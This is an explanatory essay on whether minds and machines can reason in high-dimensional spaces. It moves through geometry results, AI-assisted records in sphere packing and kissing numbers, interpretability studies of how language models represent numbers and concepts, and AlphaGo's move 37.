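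With practice, chunks can become very large. In an experiment that Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon published in 1980, a student with an ordinary memory practised recalling digits for more than 230 hours and went from about 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became a near-record mile of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. But when the experimenters switched to letters, he could recall only about six. He had learned a way to group digits, but his working memory had not grown.

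Mathematicians do the same with concepts. Someone who thinks of a hypercube as one thing can think about how two hypercubes fit together without keeping track of each one's 32 edges.

Chunking hides how the combined quantities relate to each other, which Halford and two other colleagues illustrated with speed in a 1998 paper. Speed is distance divided by time, so it relates three quantities. Once we treat it as a single quantity, we have room to think about how it changes, and so about acceleration. But then we can't see how it depends on distance and time. To work out what happens to speed if the journey takes twice as long, we have to unpack it again, and it takes up three places instead of one.

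So chunking works best when the inside of one chunk has little to do with the inside of another. In a five-way interaction, every variable changes what all the others do, so there is no obvious place to divide them. The gardener could still calculate the interaction on paper. Five variables with two settings each give 32 crops to weigh, and 31 subtractions reduce the weights to one number. She could check it and use it to plan next year's planting, but she would find it hard to explain to her neighbour what it meant.

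## How are results found in spaces that nobody can picture?

Mathematicians who study high-dimensional spaces "shed the pictures and trust the equations", as Murtagh puts it in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*. They can often calculate and check an answer that they can't picture, and it may contradict what pictures in two and three dimensions have led them to expect.

### Spheres, balls and arrows

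A square with sides of length 4 has room for four circles of radius 1, one in each corner. The circles touch their neighbours and leave a gap in the middle. The centre of each circle is 1 unit across and 1 unit up or down from the centre of the square, so by Pythagoras the distance between the two centres is √2, or about 1.41 units. The corner circle's radius takes up 1 of those units, so the largest circle that fits in the gap has a radius of about 0.41.

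In a cube with sides of length 4, the centres of the corner spheres are √3 units from the middle, so the middle sphere has a radius of √3 − 1. The same reasoning gives √d − 1 in d dimensions.

| Dimensions | Corner spheres | Radius of the middle sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 |

The faces of the cube are always 2 units from its centre. In nine dimensions the middle sphere touches them, and in ten it extends past them, even though 1,024 other spheres surround it. This happens because each new dimension moves the corners, but not the faces, further from the centre. In a hundred dimensions, the corners are 20 units away. Some people therefore imagine a high-dimensional cube as spiky. That picture helps with this problem but is wrong in another way, because a cube has no hollows between its corners.

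The volume of a ball of radius 1 is just as surprising, because it grows at first as dimensions are added and then shrinks towards zero. The "volume" is 2 in one dimension (where the ball is a line of length 2), 3.14 in two and 4.19 in three. Adding two dimensions multiplies the volume by 2π and divides it by the new number of dimensions, so five dimensions give 4.19 × 6.28 ÷ 5 = 5.26, and seven give 5.26 × 6.28 ÷ 7 = 4.72. The volume gets smaller whenever the new number of dimensions is greater than 2π. It is largest in dimension 5 and falls to 0.026 by dimension 20. The position of the peak depends on the radius (a ball of radius 2 peaks in dimension 24), but for any radius, the ball's share of the box around it falls with every added dimension. A disc fills 79% of its square, a ball fills 52% of its cube, and a ten-dimensional ball fills 0.25% of its box.

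Directions also behave differently in high dimensions, where two random ones are usually almost at right angles. If you toss a coin 10,000 times and write +1 for each head and −1 for each tail, the list is an arrow in 10,000 dimensions. A second list made the same way gives a second arrow. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by 10,000. Each product is also +1 or −1 at random, so the products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √10,000 = 100 away from zero. The cosine is therefore typically about 0.01 away from zero, which puts the arrows within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

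In a space with 10,000 dimensions, at most 10,000 arrows can be exactly perpendicular to each other. If the angles can be off by up to six degrees, a standard estimate for coin tosses shows that at least 70 billion arrows fit. This matters for how neural networks may store features.

### Patterns that break

A claim that holds in two and three dimensions can fail in higher ones. In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if equal cubes fill a space without gaps, at least two of them must share a complete face. Square bathroom tiles make this seem plausible. You can slide a row of tiles out of line with the next, but the tiles within each row still share complete edges. The conjecture is true up to dimension 7 but false in every dimension from 8 up. John Mackey found a counterexample in dimension 8 in 2002.

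*The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) settled dimension 7, the last open case. By then nobody needed to think about cubes, because mathematicians had translated the question into one about lists of numbers, as the survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes. One version uses the 279,936 possible lists of seven whole numbers from 0 to 5. Two lists count as partners if they differ by exactly 3 in at least one place and also differ in at least one other place. The first condition stops the corresponding cubes from overlapping, and the second stops them from sharing a complete face. The conjecture holds in dimension 7 if no 128 lists are all partners of one another.

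A SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, showed that no such set of 128 lists exists. A second program, which had itself been proved correct, checked the solver's proof. People can follow the translation into lists, but the solver's proof is far too long for anyone to read. People therefore cannot follow the dimension 7 result in full, but this is because of the number of cases and has little to do with picturing seven dimensions.

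Karol Borsuk asked in 1933 whether any shape in d dimensions can be divided into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two points. A disc, for instance, can be cut into three equal slices. The answer is yes in two and three dimensions, and mathematicians generally expected it to be yes in every dimension until Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai published *A counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture* in 1993. According to *Some old and new problems in combinatorial geometry I* (2015), their method gives counterexamples in dimension 1,325 and in every dimension above 2,014. Others gradually found counterexamples in lower dimensions, down to 298. Bondarenko (2013), in *On Borsuk's conjecture for two-distance sets*, used 416 points to build one in dimension 65, and Jenrich (2013), in *A 64-dimensional two-distance counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture*, used 352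 of those points to build one in dimension 64.

In August 2026 an AI model found a counterexample one dimension lower. *An AI-Generated Counterexample to Borsuk's Problem in Dimension 63* (2026) credits the example and the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. Yibo Ji, who submitted the paper, checked the result. The argument starts from 320 of Bondarenko's points, which lie in a 63-dimensional space. Any group of them with a smaller diameter than the whole set contains at most five points. Borsuk's conjecture allows 64 pieces in dimension 63, and these can hold at most 64 × 5 = 320 points, so the known points were one short of a counterexample.

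The model made the missing point by taking one of Bondarenko's other points, which lies outside the 63-dimensional space, and projecting it straight down into the space. It then moved the projected point outwards by about 7% to give it the right distances to the other points. The new set has 321 points, and each piece can still hold at most five of them, so 64 pieces aren't enough.

A mathematician can read this argument in an afternoon. Nobody had published the step in the previous thirteen years, but that is only mild evidence that people could not find it, because we don't know how many had looked. Borsuk's conjecture remains open in every dimension from 4 to 62, so people and machines still have much to find.

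### A function in place of a picture

The best evidence that people can reason about spaces they can't see comes from sphere packing, the problem of filling as much of a space as possible with equal spheres. In three dimensions, stacking spheres the way greengrocers stack oranges fills about 74% of the space. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing is denser, and Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculation.

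In eight dimensions, the best candidate for the densest packing of equal spheres was an arrangement called E8. It has a sphere centred on every point whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers. In *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, Viazovska (2016) proved that no packing is denser.

Her proof uses a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003, which sets a limit on every packing at once. Suppose that the centres of any two spheres are at least √2 apart, as in E8. The method needs a function that depends only on distance and meets these conditions:

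- It equals 1 at distance zero.
- It is zero or negative at every distance of √2 or more.
- Its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves and gives the strength of each, equals 1 at frequency zero and is never negative.

In a packing whose centres form a regular grid, we can measure the distance from one centre to every centre, itself included, and add up the function's values at those distances. The chosen centre contributes 1. All the others are at least √2 away and contribute zero or less, so the total is at most 1.

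The Poisson summation formula gives another way to work out the same total. It adds up the strengths of certain waves and divides by the amount of space per sphere. The wave of frequency zero contributes 1 and no other wave subtracts anything, so the total is at least 1 divided by the space per sphere. Both statements can be true only if each sphere has at least one unit of space. A sphere of radius √2/2 in eight dimensions has a volume of π⁴/384, or about 0.254, so no such packing can fill more than about 25.4% of the space. E8 fills exactly that much. (A longer version of the argument covers irregular packings.)

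This argument doesn't require anyone to picture an eight-dimensional sphere. The hard part was finding the function. For the limit to match E8, both the function and its transform must be zero at every distance that occurs between different centres in E8. Cohn and Elkies had conjectured that such a function exists, but *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing* (2016) says that what it might look like "remained mysterious despite considerable effort". Viazovska built it from modular forms, a family of highly symmetrical functions from number theory. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) reports that other mathematicians quickly understood her proof, and that within a week she, Cohn and three colleagues had found the corresponding function for dimension 24.

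*New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) has since applied similar functions to a related problem and solved it in the same two dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) includes new limits on packing density in high dimensions, which Murtagh describes as breaking a 48-year-old barrier.

The sphere packing problem does not get steadily harder as the number of dimensions grows, as it should if the lack of a picture were the main obstacle. Cohn (2024), in *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation*, wrote that a rigorous solution in four dimensions was still far out of reach, although four-dimensional space is the closest of these spaces to our own. Even the solution in three dimensions, which everyone can picture, required Hales's enormous proof. Dimensions 8 and 24 were more manageable because they contain exceptionally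 symmetrical arrangements.

### What machine searches have added

Computers have mostly helped with a different kind of problem, constructing something better than the best known example. Suppose the cards in a game have eight features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards form a "line" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to put as many of the 6,561 possible cards as you can on the table without a line. Mathematicians call a collection without a line a cap set, and for years the largest known had 496 cards.

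In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a cap set of 512 cards, found by a system called FunSearch. A language model wrote short programs that gave every card a priority. A fixed procedure went through the cards in that order and kept each one that didn't complete a line. The programs that kept the most cards went back to the model as examples to improve on. Since the output was a short program and not just a list of cards, people could read it. The researchers noticed a symmetry among groups of coordinates in one program for a related problem. They then restricted later searches to solutions with that symmetry and found better ones.

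Another problem of this kind is to find the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in ordinary space. Mathematicians know it exactly only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. A proposed arrangement is easy to check in any dimension, because two of the touching spheres don't overlap exactly when the cosine of the angle between their directions from the central sphere is at most 1/2. For 593 spheres, that means checking 175,528 pairs.

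AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system that also uses language models to improve programs, raised the record in dimension 11 from 592 to 593. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the researchers fixed the number of spheres and asked the system to place them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents on a public website, where they could see each other's best attempts, then reached 604. One agent reduced the overlaps in an almost valid arrangement of 594 spheres until they were almost zero, and found that the numbers relating the spheres were close to whole numbers. Rounding them made the arrangement exactly valid. Later analysis showed that all the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared the same 496 directions, which led to a search among more general algebraic constructions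 and then to the arrangement of 604.

Changing the representation helped in other dimensions too. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes PackingStar, a system that fills in a table of the cosines of the angles between spheres instead of working with their positions. One player adds rows to the table, and another removes rows that hinder progress. The system improved the records in dimensions 25 to 31, and mathematicians used its building blocks to improve a related arrangement in dimension 18.

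*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao et al., September 2026) reported new records for nineteen different dimensions, found by an AI research system called Qiushi Engine. In dimension 25, the system moved a layer of 552 points as a single block to make room for one more sphere. In dimensions 49 to 55, it extended a 48-dimensional arrangement of 52,416,000 spheres by a method that drew on earlier human work. Less than six weeks later, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, 2026) used the same construction to beat all seven of those records and set six more.

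Nobody could inspect 52 million spheres one by one, but the step from 48 dimensions to 49 needs only a little arithmetic. Kamenetsky selects 14,386 of the spheres, chosen so that the cosine between any two of their directions is at most 1/3. He replaces each with two copies, one tilted 30 degrees up into the new dimension and the other 30 degrees down. For two different spheres tilted the same way, the cosine is now at most:

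(3/4 × 1/3) + 1/4 = 1/2

For the two copies of a single sphere, it is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Both are just within the limit, and the remaining pairs are also fine. There is room for one more sphere at each end of the new axis, so the total is 52,416,000 + 14,386 + 2 = 52,430,388. A computer had to find the 14,386 spheres, but a person can understand why the construction works.

People without such systems have also kept setting records. Cohn and Li (2024) made the first improvements in dimensions 17 to 21 since 1967. In dimension 12, the record of 840 had stood since 1971. The AI system in *GigaEvo* (2025) was meant to beat it but only equalled it. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, beat it by studying the structure of the known arrangements. Most of these consist of two blocks of 60 points each and 720 points that connect the blocks. The three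 mathematicians kept the 720 fixed, experimented numerically with the blocks, and found that 48 of the 60 points in each block could shift continuously without causing any overlaps. They used this freedom to choose better starting positions for a computer search, which found room for an 841st sphere.

### What a feel for twelve dimensions might add

None of these people could picture the spaces they were working in. Viazovska can still explain why E8 is the densest packing, and she and her colleagues could adapt the idea to another dimension, so it would be odd to say that she lacked that thought. There is no sign that the machines pictured these spaces either. They wrote programs, filled in tables and tested logical conditions, so their records are evidence of good searching and useful representations, but little evidence about whether a mind could have a direct feel for high-dimensional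 space.

Such a feel might still greatly affect what a mind can find. Twelve balls around a thirteenth in ordinary space fit loosely, and anyone who handles a model will notice within seconds that they can roll about. Mathematicians needed numerical experiments to discover similar looseness in the 840-point arrangements, 55 years after the first one appeared. A mind that could handle twelve-dimensional models might have noticed it immediately and looked for the extra space. It could then have explained the discovery to us in coordinates.

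A mind that could picture these spaces would still have had to prove its results. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory could picture the gaps between twelve balls touching a central ball of the same size, but they disagreed about whether a thirteenth would fit. Newton said it would not, and nobody proved him right for more than two centuries.

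## Do neural networks reason in thousands of dimensions?

Many of the programs that set these records use neural networks, which work with lists of thousands of numbers. The networks might therefore think in a way people cannot follow. In a few cases, researchers have worked out in detail what a network does, and found its methods strange but understandable.

### From text to directions

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-J, a freely available model from 2021, each list has 4,096 entries. At first, a list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. Each of the model's 28 layers then computes another 4,096 numbers, using information from that token and earlier ones, and adds them to the list entry by entry. After the last layer, the model uses the list to score every token in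 its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

A single entry in the list usually has no clear meaning, so researchers look for directions. If a model had only two entries per list, and added 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second whenever the text was in French, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would represent the feature "French". We measure how much of this feature an activation vector contains by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The vector (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so it contains a lot of "French", while (−4, 3) gives −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so it contains none.

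Two dimensions have room for only two arrows at right angles, but a network can store three features there by representing them as arrows 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at full strength, it reads as 1 and the other two read as −0.5. Units that turn negative totals into zero remove these false readings. If two features are present, each reads as 0.5 and the absent one as −1, so the result is weaker but still right. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. This method works as long as few features are present at once.

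This is called superposition, and many researchers think language models use it on a huge scale. With thousands of dimensions there is far less interference, because a vast number of arrows can be almost perpendicular to each other. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features. Researchers choose the size of such a dictionary, so this is not a count of the model's concepts, but it gives an idea of how many patterns researchers may have to sort through.

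### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Seven hours after eight o'clock, it is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to do the same kind of sum on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

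At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. The researchers then examined its internal workings to find out how.

For example, on an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the sum lands on 3.

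The network has no direct way to store an angle. Instead it stores each number's position on the circle as two quantities, the cosine (how far up the point is from the centre) and the sine (how far to the right). Two formulas from school trigonometry then combine the positions:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosine and sine are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8. The first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The resulting point is level with the center and as far right as possible, which is three o'clock.

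Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The right answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 hours, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so a wrong answer can score 0.998 and almost tie with the right one. The network avoids this by using five circles and adding their scores. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. An answer that is too high by one scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. Only the right answer gets the top score on all five circles, and if the circles count equally, no wrong answer totals more than 2.6.

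There is good evidence that the network works like this. Its performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five waves from its calculations, and improved slightly when they instead removed everything at other frequencies. The network's lists have 128 entries and its hidden layer has 512 units, but the last step uses only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles.

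Few people would think of adding whole numbers this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator, trained to do such sums with pictures in place of numbers, also used waves and trigonometry. But other researchers found small networks that get the same answers by a different method, nicknamed "Pizza", so right answers alone don't show which method a network uses.

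### How large models add and count

A network trained only to add might be a special case. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three general-purpose language models, including GPT-J, as they added whole numbers from 0 to 99. All three represented a number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and along a straight line. The position along the line rises steadily with the number, so combining it with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase.

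To add 36 and 58, for example, start with the circle that repeats every ten, where 36 is at 216 degrees and 58 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, so the answer ends in 4. On the circle that repeats every hundred, the angles are 129.6 and 208.8 degrees, and their sum of 338.4 corresponds to 94. The second circle could give the answer alone, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the result. The first circle makes the last digit much clearer.

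The helix needs nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle, although GPT-J has 4,096 available. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum and replaced its internal representation of the first number with the one from a different sum. This pushed the model towards the other sum's answer. A replacement built only from the helix had about 86% of the effect of replacing the whole vector.

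Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model starts a new line before the text runs into the margin. Most people do this without thinking, but a language model can't see the page. It receives a sequence of tokens and has to compute how many characters are in the current line, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. In one test, the limit was 50 characters and the line already had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model had to start a new line.

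Claude 3.5 Haiku represents lengths from 1 to 150 as points on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A straight line would need only one dimension, but the points would have to be very close together or the line very long. Giving every length its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring lengths distinguishable with only six.

Extra dimensions also let the model rotate the curve. One part of the model turns the curve for the current length to line up with a similar curve for the page width, offset by a few characters, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full. Other parts do the same with different offsets, and their combined results show how much room is left. When the researchers replaced the current length with a different one in those six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line.

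In all these cases, the network's method used far fewer dimensions than the network had, and people came to understand it. But the cases may not be typical, because people already understood addition and line lengths, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues say that this kind of analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for more complex concepts. Even in arithmetic, when GPT-J divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved a simple equation, the helix captured less of what the model was using than a generic statistical summary of the same size. Another group has argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

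### Reasoning without words

When a language model works through a problem in writing, it computes a long activation vector at each step, uses it to choose one token, and starts the next step from that token. Later steps can use some of the earlier calculations, but the last layer's result reaches them only as that one token. This seems wasteful, and it forces the model to choose one way to continue when several look promising.

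In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried removing this step. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's final activation vector, which they call a continuous thought, straight back into the model as its next input. They first trained the model to solve problems with written reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, starting with the first.

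One set of problems were logic puzzles with made-up categories, where the model had to find a path from "Alex is a grimpus" through statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" to the right conclusion. When the researchers made the model switch back to words after one continuous thought, it divided its probability among several next steps. In one puzzle it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two thoughts it gave 87% to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. A model that had written down "lempus" after the first thought would already have been on the wrong path.

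The percentages of right answers make the method look impressive until one gets to the last row:

| Method | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) | School maths (GSM8k) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Reason in words | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same gradual training, with dummy tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |

The dummy tokens are identical and carry no information from one step to the next, yet they did almost as well as continuous thoughts on the logic puzzles. Most of the improvement on those puzzles must have come from the gradual training. On school maths, continuous thoughts beat the dummy tokens by ten percentage points, so they did help there. Reasoning in words scored nearly nine points higher than continuous thoughts, but used about three times as many tokens. All these results come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

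In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and Hao (2025) gave a theoretical explanation of how continuous thoughts could help. If Alex belongs to four categories, one vector can be the sum of the vectors for all four. The next step can replace each of those with the vectors for the categories it leads to, so the model explores every branch at once. A model that reasons in words has to pick one branch at a time and may get stuck. Here "superposition" means holding several possible next steps in one vector, not storing more features than there are dimensions. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) showed mathematically how training a simplified two-layer network could produce this behaviour without anyone specifying it.

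Later tests suggest that this rarely happens in models that have already learned from ordinary text. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found some signs of superposition in models trained from scratch to reason with continuous thoughts, but none in models that had learned from ordinary text first, whether or not they then received extra training in continuous thoughts. These models either collapsed the possibilities into one or never used them, and found a shortcut to the answer instead. One proposed reason is that ordinary training teaches a model to settle on a single next token.

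*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that directly disturbing Coconut's continuous thoughts made little difference to its answers. The thoughts mostly acted as placeholders and tended to pick up superficial patterns in the training data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a similar study using chess, argues that the model's learned weights matter, rather than its continuous thoughts. These findings fit the dummy-token result in the original experiment.

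Continuous thoughts have also depended on human language so far. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual replacement of written steps, their model did no better than one that answered immediately. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rival method called CODI, which trains a model to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in words. Perhaps larger models will learn to reason in vectors without this help, and their reasoning would then be much harder to read. But nobody has shown that a model using Coconut has an idea it could not have written down.

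### What models can and cannot put into words

A model that writes in ordinary language still does a great deal of computation in its activation vectors. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic studied how much of this computation the model could report. For each token in the vocabulary, they measured which small changes to an activation vector make the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later. Averaging the results over a thousand texts gave them one direction for each token, such as a "spider" direction. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in its activation vectors.

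This small part matters a lot for reasoning. When the model correctly answers that the animal that spins webs has eight legs, the "spider" direction is active even though the word never appears in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activation vectors, the answer changed to six. Similar swaps worked in 70% of the two-step questions tested.

The researchers also tested whether the rest of the vector had more influence on the answer. They built a fuller representation of each unspoken idea and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the word part.

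When these models connect two facts internally, the intermediate step is usually a concept with an ordinary human name. This is evidence against the idea that they routinely reason in concepts we have no words for. It is not conclusive, because the method looks for directions that match single tokens and would miss a concept that no single token names. The method also sometimes produces words that make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or ideas they have failed to recognise.

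The model can also hold only a few such ideas at once. When it processed a list of unrelated words, only about six were active at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. That is not obviously better than the four or so items that people can hold in mind. But a model has a big advantage in that it can access its earlier internal states without the forgetting that affects human memory.

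More than 90% of the variation therefore lies outside the part that the model can easily put into words. Much of it seems to be bookkeeping, such as grammar and line breaks. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could use the line length in one form to place line breaks and report it in another. While the model was continuing a passage, no number for the line length showed up among the word directions, and swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. But when the researchers asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65".

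People may still be able to understand a process that the model cannot report. Researchers worked out the twisting curve behind the line breaks even though nothing in the model's own words describes it. A process that nobody has worked out also need not involve a deep idea. When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions in the middle layers, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. We might have expected it to manage two steps if the unreported part contained a powerful alien form of reasoning.

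### Brains have many dimensions too

People can't report most of what their brains do either. A reader's brain turns lines and curves into words without the reader noticing how, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes some information widely available for speech and reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), addresses the separate question of whether anything similar in a model could amount to consciousness.

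Brains also represent things in many dimensions. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular kind of task. The activity of the whole group of neurons had almost as many dimensions as the experiment could have revealed, but fewer when the monkeys made mistakes.

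A simple decision shows why extra dimensions help. Suppose an animal should press a lever if it sees a light or hears a tone, but not if it gets both. One neuron responds to the light and another to the tone. On a graph of their activity, the two cases for pressing are at opposite corners of a square, and the two cases for not pressing are at the other corners. No straight line separates them. Now add a third neuron that responds only to the light and tone together. Add the first two activities and subtract twice the third:

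- Neither: 0 + 0 − 0 = 0
- Light only: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1
- Tone only: 0 + 1 − 0 = 1
- Both: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

The animal can now press whenever the total is above one half. Artificial networks benefit from extra dimensions in the same way.

In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing some 2,800 natural images. They ranked the dimensions of the activity by how much variation each contained. The hundredth dimension contained roughly a hundredth as much variation as the first, and the amounts kept shrinking gradually, with no point after which the rest could be ignored. So a mouse looking at a photograph also computes in a very large number of dimensions.

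GPT-J represents each token with 4,096 numbers, but this isn't good evidence that it understands high-dimensional geometry. A mouse's brain activity also takes many numbers to describe, and nobody concludes that mice understand such geometry. Even with 4,096 numbers for each token, GPT-J got almost a fifth of its sums wrong when it added numbers below 100.

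## What have game-playing programs found that experts had missed?

A network can have long activation vectors without being good at anything. Board games are a better place to look for a superior way of thinking because researchers can measure speed and quality separately. They can count how many positions a program examines before each move, cut that number to nearly zero, and see how well the program still plays.

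### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and usually make it closer to the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly.

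Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to move 37 and went on to lose the game. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Its engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was based on calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The engineers got that estimate from AlphaGo. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, one of the program's networks had learned from 30 million positions in strong players' games to predict where a person would move. Another had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to predict the winner. So AlphaGo could rate a move as very unlikely for a human and still choose it. In the fourth game, which Lee won, he found a move that AlphaGo also rated at 1 in 10,000, so a person can evidently think of a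 move that rare.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still says that this "single creative play" demonstrated the potential of AI (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Analysis with stronger Go programs suggests the move was good but less momentous. In the discussion thread *What was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, an open-source program, says that modern programs' estimate of who is winning hardly changes around that point. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one other move first and, after the reply, the same shoulder hit.

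AlphaGo's prediction of human play gave move 37 almost no probability, so AlphaGo needed its search and its estimate of who was winning to find the move. A recent KataGo network, after much more training, gives it a probability of about 25% before any search.

Some of the move's purpose was clear within a day. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, connected it with two earlier AlphaGo moves that had also looked odd, and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. KataGo's developer thinks the rest is hard to put into words. The possible continuations are not complicated, but a player has to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals in 2016 didn't have the intuition for this, and he suspects that any who have it now got it mostly from practising with programs, not from an explanation.

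Other discoveries are easier to explain. A player can invade a corner by placing a stone three lines from each edge. In the textbook sequence, the invader takes the corner but the opponent gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board, so experts considered the invasion a poor choice early in the game. AlphaGo invaded early and left out the last few moves of the sequence, which gave the opponent much less strength outside the corner. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, report that at least one professional had already tried this in an official game. AlphaGo also once played six stones along the second line from the edge, where, according to a Go saying, there is only defeat. The stones gained little territory, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo used this to win.

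Almost any club player can follow the reasoning behind the corner invasion. Experts had missed it because they had stopped looking there.

### Fewer positions, better moves

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. In a 2018 paper, David Silver and colleagues reported that it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. Its network picked out promising moves and estimated who would win, so AlphaZero could skip most of the positions Stockfish examined.

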